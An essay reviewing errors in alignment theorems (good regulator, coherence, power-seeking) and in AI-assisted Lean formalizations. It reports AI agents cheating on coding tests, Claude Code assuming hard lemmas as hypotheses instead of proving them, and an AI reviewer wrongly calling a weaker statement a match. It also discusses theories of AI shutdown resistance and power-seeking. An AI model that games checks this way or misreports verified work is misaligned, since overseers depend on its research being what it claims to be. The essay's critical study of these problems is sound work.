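Later work on debate has changed the assumptions. The 2023 theorem requires a chain of reasoning that people could check in full if they had the time. Without one, a dishonest debater might quickly produce an argument whose flaw would take an honest debater exponentially long to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a different protocol to deal with such arguments. In *Outcome indistinguishability* (2025), Irving announced a Lean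 proof of a related learning theorem by Dwork and others, but noted that the original also covers how much data is needed.

### Who checks alignment proofs

No known audit has counted the errors in a fixed sample of alignment theorems, so alignment theory has no error rate comparable to Lamport's figures for Bergman's reviews. The corrections described here come from two research programs whose members are unusually open about their mistakes, and these corrections can't show how common errors are in the rest of the field.

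Much of this work appears first on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, where readers check it in the comments and no referee has to approve it. Commenters on the August 2025 proof offered congratulations, and one of them posted a summary after reading only the introductory recap. One reader of the resampling post called the scaling step "magic" and was "kinda suspicious of it", but wrote that everything else made sense. The suspicion was nearly right, since the mistake was in combining that step with the approximation that follows it.

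Gillen and Harwood spent about 20 hours on the proof before they found the flaw, and several more days verifying it. They had planned to work on the bounty problem, but Wentworth and Lorell solved it first, so they decided to improve the bound instead. A research grant paid for Harwood's part of the later work. Few people have the background and time to check someone else's theorem this closely, and without the bounty Gillen and Harwood might not have done it.

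In *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell say they might also pay part of the prize for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it rules out similar theorems. They ask for roughly the same rigor as in their own posts, which is fairly loose. Wentworth had said of earlier work that he aimed for a physicist's level of rigor and expected his proofs to contain subtle errors.

The same authors also publish their failed conjectures, including two that they never presented as theorems. They had hoped to prove that two agents with nearly the same predictions must have nearly the same natural latents, but *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample. While trying to repair the resampling proof, they also proposed a general rule for how errors add up over several redrawings, which Lorell soon refuted numerically.

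The resampling error lasted two months before it was publicly corrected, compared with more than three years for the Adam error and 13 years for the one in the tree-search proof. The authors accepted the correction without dispute, and a note at the top of the August post now warns that a step was invalid. Formal review does not guarantee that errors are caught, since the conference version of the debate protocol still contains the loophole.

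Quick correction helps only with errors that somebody finds, so it doesn't make up for limited review. The August theorem had a cash prize, prominent authors and two readers who wanted to improve it. A less popular theorem with the same mistake could go uncorrected for years, and its comment section would look the same as that of a correct theorem nobody had checked.

### False confidence without sabotage

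AI systems now write some of these proofs, which could make review even less thorough. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research and people use the results to judge whether the next, more capable agent is safe. They argue that the plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

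The argument depends on how hard the work is to check. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can verify success, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. People are also bad at judging many of the fuzzy tasks in alignment, such as deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a deployed system. Agents trained on people's judgments will learn the mistakes in them. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

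Human researchers make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to spot. Training rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some will be unlike human mistakes. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce more work than people can read carefully, and could eventually produce arguments that no person can follow.

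Their last reason is that copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. For illustration, suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and a safety assessment fails only if all ten are wrong. If the errors are independent, the assessment has a one in ten billion chance of failing. If all ten papers rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%. An assessment that treats the papers as independent would be far too confident, even if each paper reported its own uncertainty correctly.

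Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect undetected errors but do not estimate how often they occur. Their evidence from current models consists of errors that people caught, such as false proofs and attempts to cheat on coding tests, and they say that many of these are still relatively easy to catch.

Proving a mathematical result has been given as an example of a crisp task. The Lean proof of August 2026 fits that description because a computer can check it, no matter who or what wrote it. A prose proof fits less well. Experts could verify the resampling lemma in principle, but Wentworth, Lorell and two careful readers all believed it until they stopped attributing the counterexamples to errors in their software. Lean also can't determine whether KL divergence is the right measure of error for concepts, a question that Wentworth and Lorell reopened when their lemma failed. Choosing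 the measure is a fuzzy task, and the choice determines whether the lemma is true.

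## Alignment theorems cited for more than they prove

Lean can check whether the natural-latents theorem follows from its hypotheses, but not what the theorem implies about a real AI system. Three older results illustrate the difference. The core mathematics of each is sound, but people cite it for a conclusion that needs at least one more premise.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. The title became a slogan suggesting that a capable AI system must contain a model of the world.

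In their setting, a system is in a random state $S$. The regulator sees the state and takes an action $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. A regulator is good if it makes $Z$ as predictable as possible, which means minimizing the entropy of $Z$. For example, a heating controller that checks the weather might face these room temperatures:

| Weather | Gas heating | Electric heating | No heating |
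|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 °C | 20 °C | 5 °C |
| Mild | 35 °C | 35 °C | 20 °C |

The best controllers heat the room in cold weather and do nothing in mild weather, so the room is always at 20 °C.

The proof is short. Suppose that in some state a regulator chooses at random between actions with different outcomes. Always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall would make $Z$ more predictable, so the regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state. It can still choose at random between actions with the same outcome, such as gas and electric heating. Conant and Ashby rule this out by requiring the regulator to be as simple as possible. The action is then a function of the state, $R = h(S)$, and this function is their "model".

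The theorem is much weaker than the slogan that every good regulator is a model. A controller that flips a coin to choose between gas and electric heating does its job perfectly, but its action isn't a function of the weather, so not every good regulator is a model even in this sense. The word "model" is also too strong. If the house is so well insulated that it stays at 20 °C without heating, the simplest good controller never turns the heating on. Its action is a constant function of the weather and contains no information about it. The paper's abstract calls the regulator "isomorphic" to the system, which would normally require a different action for each state.

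The theorem also doesn't require the regulator to contain a representation of the system, because the regulator receives the system's state directly and can look up the action in a table. The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary thermostat, which measures the outcome (the room temperature) but not the weather. Artificial life researchers have built many agents that apparently manage their tasks without an internal model.

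*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that the original paper on the theorem has over 1,700 citations but doesn't clearly state what it shows. The mathematician John Baez got stuck on the original paper's notation and missing hypotheses, and proved his own guess at the theorem instead.

John Wentworth repaired the theorem in two steps. In the first, the regulator sees only some evidence $X$ about the state $S$. It can act optimally using only the probabilities $P(S \mid X)$, because an action that is best for one observation is also best for any other observation that gives the same probabilities.

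Second, the regulator has to store what it has learned before it finds out which task it faces. Suppose the sky can indicate a 10%, 30% or 80% chance of rain. If the only task is to decide whether to carry an umbrella, which is worth doing above 50%, the regulator needs to remember only whether the chance was 80%. If it might instead have to decide whether to cover a haystack, which is worth doing above 20%, it also has to remember whether the chance was 10% or 30%. When the possible tasks are varied enough, a memory with no superfluous information must be equivalent to the whole distribution $P(S \mid X)$, which most people would call a model.

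*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also assumes partial observation and allows the outcome to be partly random even when the state and action are fixed.

The repaired theorem describes regulators that do as well as possible on every task. A trained system that does well on most tasks could store less, and the theorem gives no measure of how much less. This weakens the best defense of the slogan, which is that a general-purpose AI system comes close to Wentworth's conditions because it has limited memory and can't know its next task in advance.

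### Coherence theorems

A different set of theorems supports the idea that a capable AI system will act as though it maximizes some quantity. In this literature, a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. An agent maximizes expected utility if there is a number for each outcome, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms:

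- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if $X$ is at least as good as $Y$, and $Y$ is at least as good as $Z$, then $X$ is at least as good as $Z$.
- Independence: if the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$, it also prefers a chance $p$ of $X$ (and otherwise $Z$) to the same chance of $Y$ (and otherwise $Z$).
- Continuity: if the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$, then some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ is better than $Y$, and another is worse.

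The theorem does not imply that an agent loses anything by violating these axioms. A separate argument, the money pump, is supposed to show that. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it may pay a cent for each of three swaps and end up with what it started with, three cents poorer. Such a strategy is dominated, meaning that an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

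The argument about AI combines the two:

1. Unless an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Such systems can therefore be represented as maximizing expected utility.

Writers who use this argument typically add that expected-utility maximizers will gather resources and resist shutdown. They attribute the first premise to "coherence theorems". Elliott Thornley (2023), writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, checked the theorems they cite and found that none implies that premise.

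| Result | What it concerns | Why it doesn't imply the first premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms | No mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Degrees of belief that lead to sure losses | No constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms | No constraint on preferences |
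| Complete class theorem | Policies that no other policy dominates | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Thornley traces the premise to a 2007 paper in which Stephen Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities alone. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness, and the error went uncorrected for more than a decade.

### An agent with gaps in its preferences

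An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap, which completeness forbids. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the agent is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a preferential gap. Completeness is therefore not trivial, even though an agent that has to choose will choose something.

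No utility function fits these preferences. The agent has no preference between the egg and the album, so their utilities would have to be equal. It also has no preference between the album and the egg plus the dollar, so those utilities would have to be equal too. The egg would then have the same utility with or without the dollar, but the agent prefers to have the dollar.

A trader could try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and the dollar. The trader offers the album for both, then offers the egg alone for the album. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it might accept both and lose the dollar.

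Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing an option that the agent considers worse than one it has already turned down. The agent may accept the album, but it then refuses the egg alone. It keeps the album, which it does not consider worse than what it had. It has not acted against any preference, because it never preferred the egg to the album.

Thornley also proves that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent gives up A to choose between B and C. It would do this only if at least one of them wasn't worse than A. If the policy rules out B for being worse than A, then C can't be worse than B, because C would then be worse than A too.

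Thornley's claim that the policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness isn't quite right. Suppose the agent starts with the egg alone and can swap it for the album, then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. If it keeps the egg, it passes up a free dollar without violating the policy, which concerns only options it turned down earlier.

The agent can avoid this by choosing between whole plans. It rejects every plan that leads to something worse than another available plan would, picks one of the remaining plans and sticks to it. With finitely many plans and transitive preferences, at least one plan remains. The agent never has to refuse something better at a later step, because a plan that included the better option would have ruled out the chosen one. If the outcomes depend on chance, this also requires the independence axiom. Such an agent never pursues a dominated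 strategy but has no utility function, so the first premise is false.

The most developed reply is in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, which gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms. Completeness is crucial because his arguments for the other three assume it. To defend completeness, he assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still ahead. If so, swapping the album for the egg can't be irrational just because the agent once had the egg and a dollar.

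Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI is a prediction. The AI argument would need the premise that advanced AI systems disregard options they have turned down. Thornley sees little reason to expect this, since an agent that takes those options into account is harder to exploit.

Other critics objected to the title. One commenter wrote that the cited results are obviously theorems about coherence, and that by the same reasoning one could deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting, because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley replied that the name doesn't matter. He said that the von Neumann–Morgenstern result is a coherence theorem on a looser definition, but that the first premise is still false.

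The same commenter also challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley answered, "Working on it." This challenge is more serious, because the counterexample shows only that such agents are possible. Training might still produce agents with complete preferences, or with preference gaps too small to matter. In any single series of known trades, the agent with gaps ends up where some utility maximizer would. If it keeps the album, for instance, it looks like an agent that preferred the album all along. An observer can detect the gap only by comparing the agent's choices across different situations.

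A sound proof that AI systems will maximize expected utility would not show that they are dangerous. Any behavior maximizes some utility function over complete histories, such as one that assigns 1 to histories in which the agent does what it actually does and 0 to all others. Even a robot that only twitches would therefore count as a maximizer. To predict that an agent will seek power, one also needs to know something about its utility function.

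### Power-seeking under most reward functions

A theorem about power-seeking tries to get by with very little such knowledge, by considering all the ways of assigning rewards. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study environments with finitely many states, each of which has a reward. An optimal policy collects the most reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$. They define the power of a state $s$ as

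$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big],$$

where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward an agent can expect from $s$ onward when the reward function is $R$. The average runs over many reward functions, so a state has high power if it is a good starting point for many different goals. If rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

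The main results rest on a counting argument. Suppose that in a simplified game, a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and ends up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Two of them give the 10 to death, and the other four make it best to survive.

Turner and colleagues generalize this to any reward function by considering every permutation of its rewards among the states. If the options that one action opens include a copy of those that another opens, then under suitable conditions at least as many permutations favor the first action as the second. Shutdown is typically a single state with no exit, while a running agent can settle in many states. So for most permutations, a policy that maximizes average reward avoids shutdown.

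The result isn't true by definition. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has a small example in which the action leading to a state with power 3/4 is optimal with probability only 1/3, while the action leading to a state with power 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3. The theorem needs its symmetry conditions because seeking power can be a detour.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

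People cite the theorems in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" as evidence that advanced AI systems will seek power over humans. Turner and colleagues noted that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Real training rarely finds an optimal policy.

Training also doesn't necessarily give a system the goal of maximizing its reward. In many methods, the reward determines how strongly each update reinforces the preceding behavior. A network trained this way could end up with other goals, or with habits that don't amount to goals. The theorem relies on counting reward functions, and training could produce a quite different distribution of goals.

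Another missing premise is that the actual reward function resembles a typical permutation. "Most" here means most permutations, counted equally, but designers try to choose a good reward function. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, gives the analogy of someone who can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most permutations of the true moral values favor something other than helping, but this is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose at random, but argue that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

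The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. If an agent can end up in shutdown or one of three other final states, each with a different reward, shutdown is best in a quarter of the permutations. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among freely but never leave. With nine such states, Dreamland contains the best state in three-quarters (9/12) of the permutations. If agents would tend to enter Dreamland, designers would have an easy way to contain them. If agents would instead treat all of Dreamland's states as one, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do, and the argument about shutdown loses its basis too.

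A running system can bring about far more outcomes than one that is switched off, as a defender could point out. But this matters only if the system prefers some of those outcomes to others, which the theorem assumes.

Even an agent that wants power may not want much of it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- power would help achieve a wide range of goals;
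- a wide range of agents would pursue power;
- they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

Money helps with most people's goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. The argument for catastrophe depends on the claim that agents would do the equivalent of robbing the bank, but the theorem is closer to the claim that money is useful. Thorstad adds that GPT-4o refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. That is weak evidence, because a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what an agent does when it pursues a goal.

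### Retargetable decision-makers

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the assumption of optimality. It covers any procedure whose choice depends on a parameter, such as a utility function or the reward function used in training. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes $A$ to another set $B$ if some permutation turns every parameter that makes it favor $A$ into one that makes it favor $B$. If $n$ permutations do this and never produce the same parameter twice, then among the permutations of any parameter, at least $n$ times as many favor $B$ as favor $A$.

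The main example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the first move can be down, up, left, right or a jump. An agent that picks the move with the highest immediate reward is retargetable from "down" to the other moves in four ways, because the reward for "down" can be swapped with the reward for any of the other four. At least four times as many permutations of the rewards therefore favor one of those moves as favor "down".

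The theorem covers many imperfect decision-makers, including some that settle for a good enough outcome, but not an agent that chooses death whatever its parameter is. It also covers an agent that ignores its parameter and picks an outcome at random, since that agent survives two times out of three in the Pac-Man example. "Tends to seek power" can therefore be true of an agent that has no goals, which makes it a weaker claim than it sounds.

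The later theorem still doesn't show that the parameters people choose are typical. Turner and Tadepalli's best argument for its relevance is that a useful training method has to be retargetable, because people want to train systems for many tasks. They say that the step from there to real systems seeking power over humans is speculation.

Turner has since become more critical of the first paper. He now argues that optimal policies are a misleading way to think about alignment, and that the paper strongly encourages the mistake of treating reward as the trained system's goal. Turner also called it a serious error to have dismissed a critic who made the point about optimal policies early on. He thinks the later paper makes the mistake less, and that the theorems are still interesting results about systems that plan with an internal utility function. The theorems don't establish whether training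 produces such systems.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a partial defense that doesn't rely on reward. Tarsney considers agents with randomly drawn utility functions over final outcomes and proves that power, on several definitions, is useful to most of them. But no such definition can rank every pair of options, so in many situations the result doesn't predict what an agent will do.

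The prediction is firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome it likes does at least as well as it could with any other option, whatever its utility function, so there is no need to count permutations.

Tarsney still assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, but doubts the money-pump arguments meant to justify this assumption. An agent with preferential gaps might have no preference between absolute power and being switched off. Thornley has since proposed giving AI systems such gaps so that they don't resist shutdown.

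### What a proof assistant would accept

Lean would accept correct versions of all these theorems. A Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would include completeness as a hypothesis, so it would not show whether an AI system has complete preferences. Someone who formalized the whole argument about AI could add "advanced AI systems have complete preferences" as another hypothesis, and Lean would accept the result even if no real system met that condition.

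Formalization could still have exposed part of the problem. The first premise of the coherence argument is a mathematical claim, and anyone who tried to prove it in Lean would have failed to derive completeness. The agent with the egg and the album could serve as a formal counterexample. A Lean version of Conant and Ashby's theorem would have to define "model", and readers could then see that a constant function qualifies.

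Formalizing the power-seeking theorems would help less, because Turner and colleagues already define "most" precisely as a count of permutations. Even a formal statement that matched the paper exactly would not show that trained systems seek power. To show that, researchers would have to find out which goals training produces, which takes experiments on trained systems.

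## What a machine-checked proof can still get wrong

Whether a theorem applies to real AI systems is not a mathematical question. But even when a claim is purely mathematical, the statement Lean checked may differ from the one the author meant.

### What the checker certifies

Lean has many tools for writing proofs and one small program, the kernel, that checks the finished proofs. According to Coretto, the kernel certifies that if the stated hypotheses hold, so does the conclusion, with every term read according to its formal definition. The kernel does not flag a theorem for having too many hypotheses.

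An author can skip a step by writing the keyword "sorry" in its place, and Lean will accept the file with a warning. Anyone can have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. For a finished proof, the list normally includes nothing beyond Mathlib's three standard axioms. If a step is missing, the list includes an extra axiom.

The tools around the kernel can also fail. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let one command report success without producing a kernel-checked theorem. The bug affected at least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

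Most documented failures are in the statements, which the kernel takes as given. Some come from Lean's convention of giving every expression a value, so that 2/0 equals 0, as does 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. The harmless-looking claim that $a - b + b = a$ is then false for natural numbers $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, because the left side equals 3.

Nobody can prove a false statement, so the mistakes to look for in a finished Lean proof are those that leave the theorem true but weaker than its author intended, or about something else. An unnecessary hypothesis, for example, weakens the theorem and makes it easier to prove.

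### False statements that AI reviewers accepted

*AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) presents a Lean library of about 30,000 lines for statistical learning theory, built in roughly 500 hours of supervised work. People planned the proofs, and the AI agent Claude Code wrote most of them in Lean. Three of the project's statements were false, and all three went undetected through several rounds of AI review until a person constructed counterexamples.

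One of them concerned covering numbers. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ of a set is the smallest number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ that cover it, and a set is totally bounded if this number is finite for every positive $\varepsilon$. The stated bound needs a limit on the ratio $N(\varepsilon)/N(2\varepsilon)$, but the statement assumed only that the set was totally bounded, which doesn't guarantee one. If 1,000 points all lie at distance 1 from each other, a single ball of radius 1 covers them, but balls of radius 1/2 cover only one point each. For $\varepsilon = 1/2$ the ratio is 1,000, and adding points makes it as large as you like.

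Another false statement used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve. The bound holds if the rectangle is as tall as the curve's starting point and the curve only falls, but this curve could rise. The third statement was false for certain parameter values.

Zhang and colleagues describe the danger as "a successful proof of a false statement". But in these three cases, the agent kept reporting that its proof still contained "sorry", so Lean never certified anything false. The agent wasted effort proposing increasingly drastic rewrites of the proof when the error was in the statement.

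Zhang and colleagues recommend rechecking the statement whenever a proof stays unfinished. An unfinished proof is a useful but unreliable sign that the statement is wrong. In the same project, the agent also kept failing to prove a true theorem, an extension of an inequality about Gaussian variables, until people had rewritten its instructions three times.

### A symbol that meant "analytic"

In a March 2026 project, Lean certified a theorem that differed from the intended one. Ilin (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*, formalized a theorem about charged plasma. Under the theorem, a plasma in a steady state has uniform density, a Maxwellian (bell-shaped) distribution of particle velocities, zero electric field and a constant magnetic field. Google's Gemini wrote the prose proof and Claude Code translated it into Lean. Ilin supervised the formalization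 for ten days and wrote no code.

The theorem was supposed to cover smooth functions, which have derivatives of every order. The Lean version described them with the symbol ⊤, which in Mathlib means "analytic" in this context. An analytic function must also equal its Taylor series near every point. The function $e^{-1/x^2}$, with the value 0 at $x = 0$, is smooth but not analytic. All its derivatives at 0 are 0, so its Taylor series there is always 0, but the function is positive everywhere except at 0. The Lean theorem therefore left open whether a plasma could have other steady states that are smooth but not analytic.

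Ilin announced the result on a forum for Lean users, and Sébastien Gouëzel, who helps maintain Mathlib, noticed the problem immediately. He found it worrying that the error was in "the only line I've checked". Ilin replaced the symbol with a requirement of three derivatives in velocity and two in space. The corrected theorem is stronger than the one he had intended, because it doesn't require derivatives of every order.

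Ilin himself had noticed that Claude Code often assumed difficult lemmas instead of proving them, which left the main theorem with 42 hypotheses by the fourth day. In the extreme case, a theorem could assume its own conclusion. Ilin cut the hypotheses to 12 and told the agent to write "sorry" when it got stuck, which, unlike an extra hypothesis, shows up in Lean's list of axioms.

### Why counts of fixes aren't error rates

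FormalConjectures is a public collection of Lean statements, mainly of open problems. Browning and colleagues report that it contained 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026, and that its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations. The 14% ratio of fixes to statements isn't the share of statements that were wrong, because one statement may have needed several fixes and one fix may have corrected several statements. The count also leaves out errors that nobody has found. Such errors are easy to miss in an open problem because there is no known proof to test the statement against. For comparison, AI audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 *Annals* statements by Browning and colleagues, after the team had reviewed them by hand.

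Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers, covering about 10,000 problems when different versions of the same collections are included. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checked certificate of an error, such as a false statement or contradictory hypotheses. The researchers warn against reading these counts as error rates, since many of the problems are copies of each other.

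One problem in an earlier version of the CombiBench collection had contradictory hypotheses. The problem was meant to define $N$ as the shortest period of a sequence, so it required that no smaller number be a period. But 0 is smaller than $N$, and it counts as a period because shifting any sequence by 0 leaves the sequence unchanged. No sequence can meet the requirement, so an AI prover could prove any conclusion from it.

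People who audit statements make mistakes too. One example from Ammanamanchi and colleagues is an exercise about a linear map $T$ on a finite-dimensional space. It asks for a subspace that shares only the zero vector with the null space of $T$, and on which $T$ still takes all its values. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which they say the theorem needs. But the more general Lean statement is also true, because any complement of the null space works, and the axiom of choice, which Mathlib includes, guarantees that one exists even in infinite dimensions.

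### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" under a smooth external force, meaning that the speed becomes infinite in a finite time. It published a prose proof and a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) accepts that the Lean code proves the main theorem, but objects that the code doesn't show that the prose proof is correct. Coretto summarizes this criticism as the claim that the Lean theorem establishes less than OpenAI's paper does, which is accurate for some intermediate results but not for the main theorem.

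Lean can accept a formal version of a wrong informal proof if the translation corrects the error. In one example, a chatbot was given a wrong proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$, and was asked to write that argument in Lean. The proof factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x = 0$, where the polynomial equals 1. The chatbot used the correct factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. An AI system that keeps revising until Lean accepts the proof will tend to repair errors in this way, leaving the informal proof wrong.

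Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches in OpenAI's release. For functions that are periodic in two variables, Lemma 8.6 bounds the first $m$ derivatives of the solution $\varphi$ of $N\varphi = F$, where $N$ is the derivative in a fixed direction. The paper's bound uses $m+4$ derivatives of $F$, while the closest Lean theorem needs $m+5$.

The paper's proof splits $F$ into waves with frequencies $k$. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, each wave has size at most of order $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Taking $m$ derivatives multiplies this by $|k|^m$, and undoing $N$ can multiply it by another $|k|$, which leaves $|k|^{-3}$. In two dimensions, the sum of $|k|^{-p}$ over all nonzero frequencies is finite whenever $p > 2$, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a bound of order $|k|^{-4}$ instead, which requires a fifth. This mismatch gives no reason to doubt the printed lemma,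 but Lean hasn't checked the lemma as printed.

The second mismatch is in an estimate used to show that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and the Lean proof uses a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatches matter to someone who cites a lemma from the paper or adapts its method, but not to someone who needs only the main theorem. Mathematicians also don't always read the version that Lean checked. Coretto reports that in October OpenAI released two proofs of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and number theorists put aside the one verified in Lean to study the shorter one, which Lean had not checked.

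OpenAI does not appear to have answered the criticism. It describes its Lean code as formalizing "the results presented in" the paper, which could mean the main theorems or every lemma.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem. No program can therefore translate every possible text faithfully, but this doesn't rule out comparing one lemma with its Lean version. GPT-6 Astra identified each of the two mismatches in under four minutes, though Bastounis and colleagues had told it which passage to examine.

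Other mathematicians questioned whether OpenAI had solved the right problem. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the official statement of the million-dollar prize problem allows an external force, but most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without one. Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't work without the force. "The most important problem is unsolved," said Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago. A Lean statement can match the official wording exactly and still not address the question experts care about.

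### Short statements that few people can read

A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the formal proof and read only the statement and the definitions it uses. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much reading this leaves in an earlier OpenAI release of ten results from August 2026. The files with the statements made up only 0.26% of the Lean text, but they contained 218 definitions of their own, and a reader has to compare each with the usual meaning of the term. For some of the results, this takes a specialist who also reads Lean. OpenAI's records list the project as "agent-reviewed".

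One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when a group can be recovered from an algebra built from it. A critic objected that the groups in the counterexample don't meet one of the conjecture's conditions. Kallel and El Louadi say that reading the formal statement can't settle the dispute, but they also report that the statement includes this condition, with its standard definition. If so, Lean has checked that the groups in the formal proof satisfy the condition, and the objection can apply only to the prose version. An expert would still have to check the other local definitions.

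Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can certify that a formal statement matches an informal question. A mechanical comparison would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to check whether that version is faithful. This is a good argument against a *proof* of faithfulness, but AI reviewers can still be useful, since AI audits found mistakes in the *Annals* statements that people had missed.

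AI reviewers also overlook discrepancies, even disclosed ones. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 main results from OpenAI's Lean projects. One paper proves that a two-dimensional complex (a shape made of triangles and edges) with certain properties exists. The Lean statement is weaker because it doesn't limit the dimension, so a three-dimensional example would also satisfy it. OpenAI's notes mention the omission, but an AI reviewer with access to the whole project reported that the statement matched the paper.

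Shen and colleagues built a tool that extracts only the definitions a statement depends on. In this project, it reduced 4,550 declarations to 24. They have not yet tested whether reviewers make fewer mistakes with it.

### Checks on a formal statement

Reading the list of axioms is the easiest check. It exposes unfinished proofs and results assumed without proof. For example, Coretto mentions a statistics library, StatLean, that declares 44 axioms, most of them standard theorems. The list doesn't include a theorem's hypotheses, so it would not have revealed the 42 hypotheses in Ilin's project.

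A second check is to prove that all the hypotheses can hold together. At Gouëzel's suggestion, Ilin added a Lean proof that a Maxwellian with no electric or magnetic field satisfies all 12. This rules out contradictions like the one in CombiBench. But a Maxwellian is analytic, so the faulty version of the theorem would have passed this check too. A version that assumed the plasma was Maxwellian, which is most of the conclusion, would also have passed. Trying other steady states wouldn't have exposed the error either, because the corrected theorem shows there aren't any.

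Special cases are better at exposing false statements. Browning and colleagues instructed their AI auditors to try proving or disproving special cases of each theorem. Ilin submitted 220 statements to an automated prover called Aristotle, which disproved 28 of them. Some of the 28 lacked a measurability hypothesis. Such tests might have caught the false statements in AI4SLT sooner, but they are less useful for a theorem that is true but too weak.

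To check that a formal statement means what was intended, someone has to read it and every definition behind it. Ilin had read the main definitions and theorem statements himself but missed the meaning of ⊤. Gouëzel knew Mathlib's conventions and saw it at once, so a second reader is most useful if they know something the first one doesn't. Ilin warns that other definitions in the project could contain similar errors, since no expert has audited them all.

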